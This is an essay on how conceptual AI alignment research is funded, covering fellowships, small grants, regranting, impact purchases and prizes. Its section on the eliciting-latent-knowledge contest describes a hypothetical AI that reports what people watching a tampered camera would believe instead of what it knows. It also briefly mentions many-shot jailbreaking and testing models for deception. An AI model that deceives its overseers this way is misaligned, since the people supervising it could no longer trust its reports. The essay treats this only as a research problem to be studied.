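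Suppose a fellow has an 80 percent chance of finishing an experimental project during a placement, but only a 20 percent chance of finishing a conceptual one. A finished project gives a 50 percent chance of the next position, and an unfinished one gives 10 percent. An experimenter then has a 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42 percent chance of the next position, and a theorist has a 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 18 percent chance. If the next stage works the same way, 18 percent of the experimenters and 3 percent of the theorists remain after it. Experimenters are then more than five times as likely to remain, even though the selectors preferred people who finished their projects and had nothing against theory.

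The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how selectors treat unfinished work. If a mentor can explain that the theorist was making real progress, and the next employer believes it, an unfinished project might give a 40 percent chance instead of 10. Experimenters would then have a 23 percent chance of passing both stages, and theorists 18 percent. The standard assessments that employers asked for could therefore matter a lot to people like Owen. Some stages are also easier to pass than in the example. MATS's *Summer 2026* page reports that about 80 percent of recent fellows who applied to extend their projects received extensions, though fellows with little to show may not have applied.

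Employers complained to MATS that three-month projects were often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. Some suggested four-week work trials instead, which would reduce research output but let them screen four to five times as many people. A shorter trial sounds even worse for Owen, but it could suit him if the employer spent the four weeks arguing with him, since experts recognise connectors through long conversations.

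### Should newcomers start with what they can measure?

Some researchers think newcomers drift towards measurable work even without pressure from employers. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth illustrates this with an imaginary newcomer, Carol, who is studying how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. She notices that in extreme cases tampering with the sensors could make a problem undetectable, so nobody would learn from the failure. She briefly wonders whether any method could work without accurate sensors, and Wentworth thinks this is the first time she has considered the core of the problem. He complains that newcomers tend to move from such questions to easier ones.

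The forum writer tsvibt, in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), warned newcomers that the most important problems tend to be illegible, and that people who work on them can expect less funding, fewer positions and less mentorship. The post suggests that they also do some work that is more legible, keep the option to leave, and not feel too bad if they decide the sacrifice is too great. It says the advice isn't for readers who mainly want a job.

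*AFFINE*, a 2026 retrospective by the organisers of a month-long theory seminar of the same name in the Czech Republic, puts more of the blame on funders and training programmes. It argues that alignment researchers haven't yet settled how to state their central problem, so the only reliable way to produce something legible within a few months is to adopt a framework too early and do ordinary science inside it.

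But beginners are often wrong and need to find out when they are. An experiment may show within days whether someone has correctly predicted how a model will behave after training, while someone developing a theory of agency may hold on to the same mistake for years. The 2024 MATS study found connectors more likely than iterators to cling to their first ideas, and noted that many had built models of AI risk that experiments couldn't yet correct. The advice post lends this worry some support. Its author had spent about a decade on the hard problem and mentored a number of people, "with unknown success". If an experienced mentor can't tell whether the teaching works, the students will struggle to tell whether they are improving.

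This is a strong reason to give beginners some experimental work, even though, as with Ruth's benchmark, more runs won't show whether the result makes any AI system safer.

Theorists also have one fairly quick source of feedback. In a game called Builder/Breaker, a player thinks up a design for a safe AI system and then looks for the reason it can't work. The advice post recommends that newcomers break five complete proposals, do something else for a while, and then invent one or two more and break those too. A fatal flaw can be as decisive as a failed experiment, and finding one is good practice for diagnostic research. But a beginner who finds no flaw may have stopped looking too soon. The game therefore works best against a strong opponent, but experienced people are scarce.

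Newcomers could start with experiments and move to theory later. MATS's belief that experienced iterators often do well in roles meant for connectors supports this order. But by the time they move, they are known for experimental work and may have spent years without questioning the assumptions behind it. AI may also take over much of the beginner's work. Organisations told MATS that they expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. AFFINE's organisers expect AI to improve fastest at well-defined problems, leaving people to find the right questions. If these predictions are right, training newcomers mainly to run experiments makes less sense, though it isn't obvious how else most of them would develop good judgement.

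AFFINE tried another approach in a seminar with thirty participants, which its *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* dated 28 April to 28 May 2026. The organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on their output, but the participants didn't believe it and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. According to one participant, the organisers called a compulsory meeting halfway through and told everyone to stop focusing on legible output. In the organisers' view, what finally worked was telling people plainly that they were there for ambitious theory and not for anything they could make much headway on in a month. Because good mentors were scarce, participants also taught one another, using an app that listed who could explain each topic.

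The organisers believe participants came to think more freely, but admit they can't measure this and point instead to the number of whiteboards people filled. On average, participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6 out of 10. But people who choose to spend a month on theory will probably enjoy it, and it is much too soon to know whether their research will be better. About a month after the seminar, the organisers posted a funding request, *AFFINE event prep*, on Manifund. They proposed to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months while they prepared a second seminar and looked into a longer fellowship.

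## Small grants and regranting

The organisers of AFFINE were asking for two months of minimum wage. People who do alignment research without an employer often ask for small sums like that, and for years the Long-Term Future Fund was a well-known place to ask. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that encourages people to work out how to do the most good, started the fund in 2017. The fund's remit was the long-term future in general, but in its last few years it mostly supported work on AI risk. It paid individuals directly, so Owen could have applied without an employer, a university or an introduction.

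### References in place of publications

Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *April 2023* that the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants over the previous 16 months, or about $37,000 each. It accepted 37 percent of all applications and half of those that passed an initial review. Grants this small don't justify much checking. With the figures used for Owen, certainty about an average project would be worth about $2,600, enough to pay for perhaps two days of an expert's time.

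The fund dealt with this by choosing managers who already knew the field. Most made grants part-time and spent the rest of the week on research, policy or running organisations. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) defends the choice, arguing that full-time grant-makers have little contact with technical work and so find it hard to become confident in promising ideas that other people overlook or look down on.

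The managers seldom put numbers on their judgements. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) guessed that they explicitly estimated the value of 5 to 20 percent of grants. Some of these estimates covered whole classes of grants, such as those to independent researchers. An estimate for a whole class gives a funder its starting average, the 10 in Owen's case, but hardly helps it tell one applicant from another.

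The fund managers relied on other people's opinions of the applicant and on work the applicant had already finished. In December 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund (2021) gave Peter Hartree $60,000 for independent study and a few special projects. It cited several years of good work for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, very strong references and an impressive history of independent projects. This record, which includes no research papers, is good evidence that Hartree finishes things when nobody makes him, and that matters a lot for someone who will work alone. It is weak evidence about whether his ideas will be right.

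A grant from earlier that year is closer to Owen's case. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists $60,000 for Adam Shimi, the researcher who observed that machine-learning conferences hardly ever took conceptual alignment work. The money paid for a year of independent alignment research and was meant to help him move from theoretical computer science into AI. Because a grant like this also supports a career change, it can be worthwhile even if the year's research produces nothing useful. According to the fund's recusal note, one of its managers, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, took no part in the vote or the final discussion. Recusal protects donors from favouritism, but it can also exclude the manager who knows the applicant's work best.

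It is hard to say how such grants turned out. In 2023 a reader asked whether the fund had a list comparing its accomplishments with what it had promised donors. The fund's representative pointed to its old payout reports and promised another within weeks, covering the previous year's grants. A later report, from the Long-Term Future Fund (2024), gives outcomes for some grants. One student used his grant to spend more time on research instead of part-time jobs. He produced several publications, got favourable media coverage, was accepted by four of the six doctoral programmes he applied to, and graduated early enough to leave part of the grant unspent. These are good results that outsiders can easily see, whereas Owen would have had a memo and a few conversations to report. The fund published no further report of this kind before it closed.

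### The shortage of 2023

In July 2023 John Wentworth, whose research the fund was then paying for, wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that alignment grant-makers had run short of money. For years they had told him that they lacked good people and projects, but within a month or two this had reversed. One recent grant round had received far more promising applications than it could pay for. Wentworth warned that he wasn't a grant-maker and was mostly passing on what he had heard.

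He was right about the Long-Term Future Fund, at least. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) cites a fund manager's estimate, made that September, of a funding gap of $450,000 a month over the next six months. That is about 60 percent of what the fund had been paying out each month up to April.

One reader blamed the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had given money away freely in 2022. In this account, the fund's low bar meant it supported some projects that nobody should have funded, along with some very good ones whose founders had lacked connections or written poor proposals. The field grew quickly, but then the exchange failed in November 2022, promised grants never arrived, and everyone applied to the remaining funders.

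Another reader compared the AI safety grants that two of those funders had made in 2022:

| | Open Philanthropy | Long-Term Future Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Number of grants | 53 | 135 |
| Total | over $70 million | about $5 million |
| Median grant | $239,000 | $19,000 |
| Average grant | about $1.3 million | $38,000 |

This reader suspected that a known organisation could get $1 million from Open Philanthropy more easily than an individual could get $10,000 from the smaller fund. Both decisions take about the same administrative effort, and the organisation is easier to trust. Someone else replied that it mainly mattered whether the grant-makers had heard of you. Open Philanthropy's staff had reportedly said that they were short of qualified grant-makers rather than money. If so, the shortage most affected grants that need the most judgement per dollar. Wentworth similarly thought that paying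 for junior people to learn made much less sense once funders couldn't afford all the researchers they already believed in.

The discussion then turned to whether grant-makers can recognise good work at all. Wentworth said he would rather see no public funding for alignment than a great deal of it, because politicians would either hand out money for political reasons or defer to whoever passed for an expert. He added that the private funders so far had at least understood the problem well enough to notice it. A commenter who had talked with funders disagreed, claiming that most funding decisions in AI safety rested on "mostly superficial markers", with little attention to technical detail. He thought spreading money around blindly would probably not be much worse.

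Wentworth answered with a parable in which a farmer makes a leprechaun show him the tree where the leprechaun's gold is buried, ties a ribbon round it and goes to fetch a shovel. When he comes back, every tree in the forest has a ribbon. Wentworth argued that a flood of bad research likewise does harm by making good research impossible to find. The commenter preferred a simpler model, in which more money and more secure posts mean more people working on the problem. He pointed to France, which has unusually many permanent, publicly funded academic posts and 13 of the 66 Fields medals, against 15 for the United States. Another reader objected that mathematicians can check each other's proofs, whereas the mathematics in an alignment paper can be flawless and have nothing to do with reality.

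That objection seems right, and it explains why a funder struggles to tell Owen from the impostor. The claim about superficial markers is only one person's impression, but it fits what the Long-Term Future Fund published. A reference is a superficial marker if it is just a famous name on a form, but not if it is the opinion of someone who has spent ten weeks arguing with the applicant.

### Letting one expert decide

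Regranting tries to draw on better opinions by giving a chosen expert, the regrantor, a donor's money to spend at his or her own discretion. According to Manifund, which adopted the method in 2023, the FTX Future Fund pioneered it in 2022 and considered it the most promising kind of grant-making it tried. The fund closed before it could see how its grants turned out, so that verdict was an early one, and Manifund has an interest in repeating it.

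In the version that Manifund launched in 2023, donors divide their money among regrantors and can give more to those who do well. Regrantors publish a short explanation of each grant, and Manifund screens the grant before paying. Most grants were to begin with a conversation and take less than two weeks. Budgets have run from $50,000 to $400,000, as Manifund's Jesse Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, explains. (Manifund has also run impact markets, which pay for results after the fact.)

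Only the regrantor, rather than a committee, has to recognise the value of the work. A regrantor who knows Owen's field may be able to judge his memo reliably enough to fund it, even if a programme officer could not. The regrantor also has fewer people to answer to. Aidan O'Gara already made grants at Longview Philanthropy, but Manifund (2025) gave him a budget partly so that he could back work Longview might be unwilling to endorse in public.

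It is less clear how often regrantors know something that others don't. Joel Becker started regranting in 2023 with $50,000 and expected his network to bring him unusual opportunities, but he reported in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that his network had been largely unimportant. Only one grant came from asking people he knew for recommendations, and only one came from private knowledge, which he would have had anyway.

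The grant based on private knowledge funded conceptual research, though. Robert Long, a leading expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, wanted to do research but was unsure whether to ask for support. Becker paid him $7,200 for five weeks, which he would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), Long founded the research group Eleos AI a year later, and it has since raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of one of Anthropic's models. Nobody can show that the five weeks caused any of this. But a funder would need little confidence in Long to risk $7,200, and a larger foundation would probably never have considered such a small request.

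Regrantors' published reasons suggest that many of them judge conceptual work much as the Long-Term Future Fund did. In 2025, three regrantors gave $80,000 to a project on acausal interactions, in which AI systems that can't communicate influence one another's choices by predicting them. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, one of them, Thomas Larsen, wrote that he had asked several people he trusted a lot and heard only praise. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said he thought the main funders had moved towards applied research and that regrantors were well placed to support speculative basic research. He added that he didn't really know how to evaluate such research, so he would rather defer to experts, whom he hoped PIBBSS could supply.

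Ethan Perez gave a better reason for giving $100,000 to Forethought, a group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. He said its work had been among the biggest influences on his own safety research and had raised areas that he and some of his collaborators hadn't considered. Perez was describing first-hand the effect that Yudkowsky claimed for good conceptual work.

Regranting seems to reach conceptual work. Regrantors gave roughly $2 million in Manifund's 2025 cycle, and $445,000 of that, more than a fifth, went to Forethought and the acausal project. Most of the $445,000 was for Forethought, whose broad work on strategy is easier for outsiders to follow than a theory of agency. Without Forethought, the share falls to 4 percent.

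### The first grant to Timaeus

Manifund's favourite example is a grant it made in 2023 to Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues, whose group became the research organisation Timaeus. They wanted to find out whether developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's parts form during training, was worth pursuing. Most interpretability researchers study finished models. Hoogland's group suspected that many of the parts appear in phase transitions, which are fairly sudden changes in a network's internal organisation. They planned to detect these changes using singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that describes learning in models where many different settings produce the same behaviour.

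The proposal on Manifund asked for six months' funding. The group would first study very small networks that store more concepts than they have neurons, and then how language models acquire the components that let them continue a pattern from earlier in a text. In each case it would look for transitions during training and check whether these matched the structures that other researchers had found in finished models. The group had applied for other funding but had not yet received any.

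Hoogland posted the proposal through an open call. Rachel Weinberg, a regrantor who liked it, offered to add 10 percent to whatever other regrantors gave, and Hubinger accepted, as Manifund (2023) described at the time. Weinberg, Hubinger, Marcus Abramovitch and Kidd eventually gave a total of $143,200. Hubinger was the main funder, according to Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?*, and he had mentored Hoogland at MATS. Donors could easily find out that Hubinger was a respected researcher, but they couldn't have known what he thought of a former student. The Long-Term Future Fund had kept Hubinger out of its decision on Shimi two years earlier, but in this case his connection to the applicant was the main argument for letting him decide.

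Richardson writes that success meant determining whether the agenda was viable, rather than producing major papers. That would make the grant a rare case of a funder paying to find out whether an agenda was viable. The proposal is less clear. It described papers as the "unit of work", and the group expected enough evidence "to confirm that DevInterp is a viable research program". It did not specify what result would show that the agenda wasn't viable. The people who would judge this had also proposed the agenda, and they would have been out of work if they had found it unviable.

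The answer was yes. In the final report to Manifund, Hoogland called the project a major success because the main predictions had held up in several settings and the group had written papers on both of its first two topics. The group hadn't finished one planned task, sorting a network's weights by their role in each transition. It was confident that its methods helped people understand neural networks, but said it still had to show that they helped with alignment. Richardson also thinks the question "has been successfully answered in the affirmative", though he describes his understanding of the research as shallow and says he isn't well placed to judge the agenda's chances.

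Timaeus then received $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have received this money without the regrants, and claims only that they let it start several months earlier and with more security. Hoogland gives the regrants more credit, because they let other funders see who was backing the work and why. He is "pretty sure" this helped a lot. Both could be right, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund might have supported Timaeus anyway, but with less money or after more hesitation.

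### Counting later money as success

Timaeus has since merged into Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving promised Resolution $160 million, with $108 million outright and $52 million dependent on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The process took six weeks.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* treats this as a return on the 2023 grant. It credits Timaeus with 20 percent of the $160 million, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 the group raised in 2023. That is a 53-fold return, so the regrantors' $143,200 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund's regrantors had given away in total.

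The 20 percent is a guess, as Manifund admits. If only the guaranteed $108 million counts, the return drops to 36 times and the regrants are worth just under $5.2 million, which no longer quite covers everything else. Richardson's own concession is a bigger problem, because if there was an 80 percent chance that Timaeus would have found the money elsewhere, the regrantors can claim about $1.5 million of the $7.6 million, plus something for the months they saved.

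Even a perfect version of this calculation would measure how much money other funders later gave, not how much the grant improved safety. It would also score a negative result at zero, because funders don't give $160 million to an agenda that its founders have just refuted. Yet if Hoogland's group had found after six months that phase transitions were rare and the whole agenda was a mistake, that might have saved other researchers years of work, and the grant would have succeeded by the standard Richardson describes. A funder who ranks its past grants this way will learn to prefer people whose projects grow, but Owen's whole purpose is to stop projects that shouldn't grow.

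Manifund defends its programme by pointing to a few successes. This is reasonable if a few grants produce most of the value, but a donor also needs to know what each grantee would have done without the money. Another of the successes, Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had already raised $2 million when regrantors gave it $335,000.

Manifund's public records can show what happened to individual projects, which its return figures don't. In a second proposal, Timaeus asked for $670,000 for four projects and received $80,680. Hoogland's closing report in August 2026 explains the outcome of each. The group never published one study because other researchers had taken up some of its key ideas. It didn't build a planned detector for hidden behaviours in models, but someone else built something similar that worked. One idea led to a position paper and further research,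 and the group never started the project on many-shot jailbreaking (overcoming a model's safeguards with a very long series of examples). A list of publications would leave out most of this, so a funder who required such a report from every grantee would at least create a record of abandoned work.

### Friends, small budgets and renewals

Private knowledge usually comes from having worked with somebody, which also creates conflicts of interest. Hoogland had been through MATS, and two of his four funders had mentored him there or helped run it. MATS looks better when its former students do well, though there is no sign that the funders did anything wrong, and they published the grant. Kidd has pointed out that he has another conflict, because his future as a regrantor probably depends on the success of the projects he funds. In one case he funded only part of a project, to limit this conflict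 and leave room for other donors.

Recusal works in a committee because other members can still decide, but when a regrantor steps aside, the applicant is left without a grant. Publishing the reasons for each grant and limiting how much one person can give is probably the best compromise, though neither protects an applicant whom no regrantor has met. Hubinger gave money to one independent researcher partly because someone he trusted had recommended the grant. He wrote on Manifund that independent alignment research without a mentor didn't have a fantastic track record, and that he would have liked to fund the whole request but was running out of money.

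Some of this would work against Owen in particular. Manifund says that many of its best regrantors have been employees of AI companies. They may well understand the plan he criticises better than anyone at a foundation, but they may also be working on it. But he needs to convince only one regrantor, and if the first is hostile he can try another.

Small budgets limit what regrantors can do. About three quarters of the 146 grants in Manifund's 2025 cycle were for $10,000 or less. That is enough for a trip to a conference or a few weeks of work like Long's, but Owen needs a year of funding. Becker suspected that part of a $50,000 budget was too little for the kind of grant his network might have recommended. Several regrantors can combine their money, as they did for Timaeus, but then several people have to agree, and regranting loses much of its appeal.

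Researchers on short grants also have to win another grant to continue. Timaeus got about 12 percent of what it asked for in its second proposal, and it carried on only because the UK's AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the rest. By then it had papers to show them. If a researcher with a one-year grant has a 70 percent chance of each renewal, they have a 34 percent chance of reaching a fourth year, and a researcher with no papers will probably face worse odds. A scientist at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute can count on about seven years of funding. Small grants suit a question that somebody can settle in six months, or a person whom a larger funder will soon want to hire. They are a poor way to support ten years of theory unless a larger funder will take over before there are many visible results.

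### Where the programmes stand in 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure in August 2026. According to Manifund, it had given $5 to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, when it made 20 grants, down from 100 to 200 a year. Its managers had other work they thought was more valuable, and other funders had started large programmes for the same kinds of applicant.

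The manager who wrote the announcement also said that many of the grants he had been most excited about created the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism. These included grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to politics, and they took up a disproportionate amount of time. He noticed that he had begun to adjust which grants he would consider to suit the charity's operations. He thought this was a reasonable trade-off for the charity, but not one he wanted to make. Unusual projects can evidently be passed over even when the person judging them is convinced.

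The managers chose not to pass on the fund's name, because its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people and a new team would have to build its own record. They planned to spend about $2.8 million of the remaining money themselves, mostly through a shared funding round called Lightcone Commons, and to give about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund has a full-time head, and anyone can apply at any time. EA Funds, which runs it, promises quarterly reports on what the new fund supports and why.

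Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and it wants to raise at least that much for 2026, ideally $5 million. With $5 million, it would give budgets of $200,000 each to about 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 others. Its main argument is that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000, because each of them knows of a few good opportunities that nobody else has noticed. Becker's experience suggests that some will know of only one such opportunity. Manifund also invites wealthy donors, including employees of AI companies, to become regrantors with their own money. Its *Why self-fund your regranting* argues that Manifund can handle payments to individuals, which are awkward to make from an ordinary charitable account.

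Other funders now make far more small grants than the Long-Term Future Fund ever did. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 by 1 November, almost all of them in 2026, at an average of about $7,000. It decides on its smallest grants in about five days. When an initiative housed at Manifund offered $1 million this year, it received 581 applications and funded 33. With so many proposals, reviewers will have little time for a twelve-page memo from a stranger. The Transformative AI Fund might have more time, but it hadn't published any grants by 1 November, so Owen could apply but couldn't see whether it had ever paid for work like his.

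## Purchases and prizes for finished work

Owen could write the memo without persuading anyone in advance, let the groups that follow the safety plan argue about it for a year or two, and then ask a funder to pay what it turned out to be worth. The main attraction of this approach, called retroactive funding, is that the funder can judge a result instead of a proposal. She can ask the three groups whether they changed their plans. If she learns as much from their answers as she would from a good specialist's reading, the memo clears her cutoff.

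*The Case for Impact Purchase*, a 2020 post by an organiser of AI safety events, adds practical reasons. She usually starts a project within weeks of having a plan, and sometimes before she has one, while a grant takes months. Funders had turned her down without evaluating her projects, once because she had no budget and once because she had asked for less than their minimum. She also thought that paying for results protects the funder, since someone who only wants the money still has to do some good to get it. That would deal with the impostor, provided the funder can tell good work from bad once it is finished.

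OscarD (2026) argues in *AI safety prizes* that prizes suit problems where nobody can predict who will succeed but anyone can easily verify a solution. A mathematical proof, for example, is usually much easier to check than to find. OscarD thinks that in policy work it is harder to tell whether an idea is good than to come up with one.

### How large the payment has to be

Let p be the chance that the work succeeds, q the chance that the payer recognises a success, R the payment and c the cost of the work, including the researcher's own time. A researcher who doesn't mind risk will start if

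p × q × R ≥ c

Suppose a year of Owen's time costs $60,000 and he has a 20 percent chance of finding something useful. If the payer recognises every success, the payment R must be at least $60,000 / 0.2 = $300,000. If the payer recognises only half of them, R must be at least $600,000. Ruth's year costs the same, but she has perhaps an 80 percent chance of finishing a good benchmark and a 95 percent chance that the payer will notice it, so about $79,000 is enough for her. Legibility matters even when payment comes afterwards, because it determines q, the chance that the payer recognises a success.

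In principle the payer could offer more. Her average cost per attempt is $60,000 in both of Owen's cases, because she pays half as often when she misses half the successes. But a larger reward tempts people with nothing to offer. Suppose an impostor can write a memo that takes $5,000 worth of his time and has a 1 percent chance of fooling the judges. A $300,000 reward is worth $3,000 to him on average, so he doesn't enter, but a $600,000 reward is worth $6,000, so he does. Judges who overlook half the good work are probably also easier to fool, which makes the problem worse.

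### The Impact Purchase

Paul Christiano proposed certificates of impact in 2014. The next year, he and Katja Grace tried them out with $10,000 for finished projects, to be spent in ten rounds of $1,000. In *$10k of experimental EA funding* (2015), they asked each seller to name the lowest price at which the seller would undo the good their project had done. The buyer received a certificate for a share of that good. Kuhn wrote in *Explaining impact purchases* that he had sold half the impact of a blog post, so readers should now consider it only half as much of a good deed on his part.

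In the first round, the buyers chose two of eight submissions. One was Kuhn's post on whether donation matching works, and he got $600 for his half. The other $400 bought 3 percent of Oliver Habryka's work organising parties to celebrate the end of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Impact purchase first round results* (2015) explains how the buyers valued Kuhn's post. They guessed that fully understanding donation matching would bring in an extra $6,000 a year, that Kuhn had supplied a thirtieth of that understanding, and that the benefit would last three years, which comes to $600 in extra donations. They warned that these estimates were very rough and used them only to compare projects.

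The buyers didn't try to value Habryka's mentoring because it seemed too hard to assess. The submission closest to conceptual alignment research was a chapter of a doctoral thesis defending a version of Yudkowsky's view that human values are complex. Christiano and Grace judged it somewhat less cost-effective than the projects they bought. They later explained that they were so unsure about it that they doubted they would ever value it more than its author did. Another buyer considered how long MIRI would take to produce something similar and what that would cost. He thought the chapter was worth quite a lot, but he didn't buy a share either. Although the chapter was already written, the buyers disagreed about it much as they might have disagreed about a proposal.

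Waiting also didn't produce a clear price for work with more practical effects. In the second round, according to *Impact Purchase*, $1,000 bought one seventieth of two people's work in founding and running an effective altruism group in Melbourne in 2013, which values the whole at $70,000. In the third round, Christiano and Grace bought more of it at a price that valued the whole at $119,000, while someone else paid a price that valued it at $50,000.

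By the last round of the impact purchase, the organizers had spent only half the money. *Final round of the impact purchase* (2015) reports that few new people were applying and that the auction had made the process much more burdensome for everyone. The auction was designed so that sellers would do best by stating their true price. For the remaining $5,000, the organizers dropped the auction and invited sellers to send one sentence, a link and a price, which they would then negotiate. They thought blog posts and other "relatively self-contained writings" were the most promising things to sell. That preference makes sense when a buyer has $1,000 to spend and can't devote days to each submission, but it also comes close to asking for legible outputs. The scheme had been planned for a single year, and by 2020 its website was inactive.

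### The AI Alignment Prize

Christiano next paid for a prize, which he ran with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev. *Announcement* (2018), which opened the second round, described the prize as open to publicly posted technical, philosophical and strategic ideas. Entrants didn't need a paper or an experiment. *From Announcement* called the first round a success. It had drawn over 40 entries in the last two months of 2017, and the organizers gave six winners a total of $15,000 instead of the planned $5,000.

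Entries then fell to ten in the fourth round, which was open for more than five months and closed at the end of 2018. *Announcement* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2019) reports first prizes of $7,500 each to Alexander Turner, for a way of discouraging AI systems from causing side effects, and to Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, for "Embedded Agency", a series on agents that are part of the world they reason about. Ryan Carey and Wei Dai won $2,500 each, Dai for two posts, one of which pointed out neglected safety problems. These judges could evidently recognise conceptual work within months of its publication, including work that only described a problem.

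Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the prize there. Slepnev said that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and that offering ten times as much would mostly attract bad entries. Prestige would have helped, but the prize had little, and it lost some of that as entries declined. The main burden was the organisers' time, and Slepnev didn't enjoy running a project that wasn't growing.

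One commenter objected that entries should have levelled off above zero, because each remaining entrant had a better chance of winning. The decline looks even stranger given that the average payout per entry rose more than fivefold, from less than $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the fourth, while the number of entrants fell by three quarters. Slepnev thought that novelty had brought many people in at first, and that the winners, who seemed to be established researchers with polished work, had discouraged others.

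Several readers thought the prize had mostly rewarded work that would have happened anyway. One looked at all 16 awards and found no winner with a full-time project outside alignment. A winner replied that he had developed his idea in five to ten hours a week, alongside coursework and research on designing molecules. But he was thinking about alignment on his daily walks regardless of the prize.

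The best evidence that the prize had an effect came from the researcher who wrote an essay setting out the learning-theoretic agenda. She normally avoided publishing anything without a substantial theorem, and said she probably wouldn't have written the essay without the prize, or would have written it much later. By 2025 the agenda had four named funders. Nobody can say how much the essay contributed to that, but the small prize seems to have persuaded her to explain why her research mattered, which makes the next funder's job easier.

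A defender of the prize thought a year was too short to judge it. He conceded that paying established researchers for what they would have done anyway wastes money at first, but said other people have to see prizes arrive regularly before they will spend six months working towards one. He wanted organisers to commit in advance to awarding prizes for a good while. The prize closed at about the time this effect might have begun. Slepnev came to think instead that beginners need small, gradual rewards, and that subsidies for study and mentoring would be a better use of the money. One of the organisers promised to write up what they had learned, but a commenter who later looked for the post couldn't find it.

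### Prizes for eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded in 2021, defined its contest much more narrowly. The contest was about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it knows. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* describes the standard example. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and its trainers reward it for truthfully answering whether the diamond is still there. But the trainers rely on cameras, which a robber might tamper with. The system could therefore learn to give the answer that people watching the screen would believe, even when it knows the diamond is gone.

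The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already thought of many training methods and found a case in which each would fail. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* set out these counterexamples and offered at least $5,000 for any new method that survived all of them. A method could win even if it failed, as long as ARC had to find a new counterexample to show this, so the contest was a version of the Builder/Breaker game with prize money. The top prize was $50,000. ARC also gave four people a total of $11,000 for proposals they had made before the contest.

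*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the largest award in the first batch was $20,000, to Sam Marks. ARC's results list only him under one strategy, which is to penalise sudden changes in a system's answers during training. Suppose the robber puts a screen in front of the camera showing a film of the untouched room, and does it faster on each attempt, until the screen goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. An honest system's answers would hardly change between the last attempt the camera recorded and the first it missed, but a system that reports what people would believe would suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe". ARC's counterexample was a system that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence about the diamond barely alters the sentence but reverses its meaning, so honest answers would also change abruptly after small changes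 inside the system.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The proposals were ideas about a hypothetical vault, far from anything a benchmark could score. ARC could still judge them because it had set the problem and published the usual counterexamples, which raised q in the formula by letting entrants check their own work first.

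ARC admitted that the judging still involved many fuzzy decisions and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and said it had no time to correct mistakes. It warned that failing to win wasn't a consistent sign of a proposal's value. Some submissions gave ARC new ideas or counterexamples, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and nobody won more than $20,000. The contest looks expensive as a purchase of new ideas, but ARC had said from the start that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute. It ran the contest for a fixed period that ended in February 2022.

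David Dalrymple, who won a prize for earlier work, gave part of the money away. He estimated that he would have been half as likely to have his idea if he hadn't read a comment by Scott Viteri. He divided the credit by Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri's comment adds 50 percentage points to the chance of the idea if it comes after Dalrymple and nothing if it comes before him, for an average of 25. Dalrymple therefore suggested that ARC give Viteri 25 percent of the $5,000 prize, and he believed ARC had done so. Owen's best work might be a conversation that changes somebody's mind, and this is a rare case of someone being paid for such a thing. The payment depended entirely on Dalrymple's memory and honesty.

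### Asking again after a year

Every December since 2019, readers of LessWrong, a forum where much conceptual alignment work appears, have reviewed posts from the previous calendar year, the newest of which are about a year old by then. In this LessWrong Review, they nominate posts, write assessments and then vote. Each voter has a limited number of points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them. The site has printed some of the best posts as books.

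After a year, readers have evidence they didn't have at first. Someone may have tried to build on an idea and found that it didn't help, or may notice that they still use a distinction they thought trivial when they read it. The author can also say what was wrong. For conceptual work, which no experiment will settle, these reports may be the nearest thing to a result.

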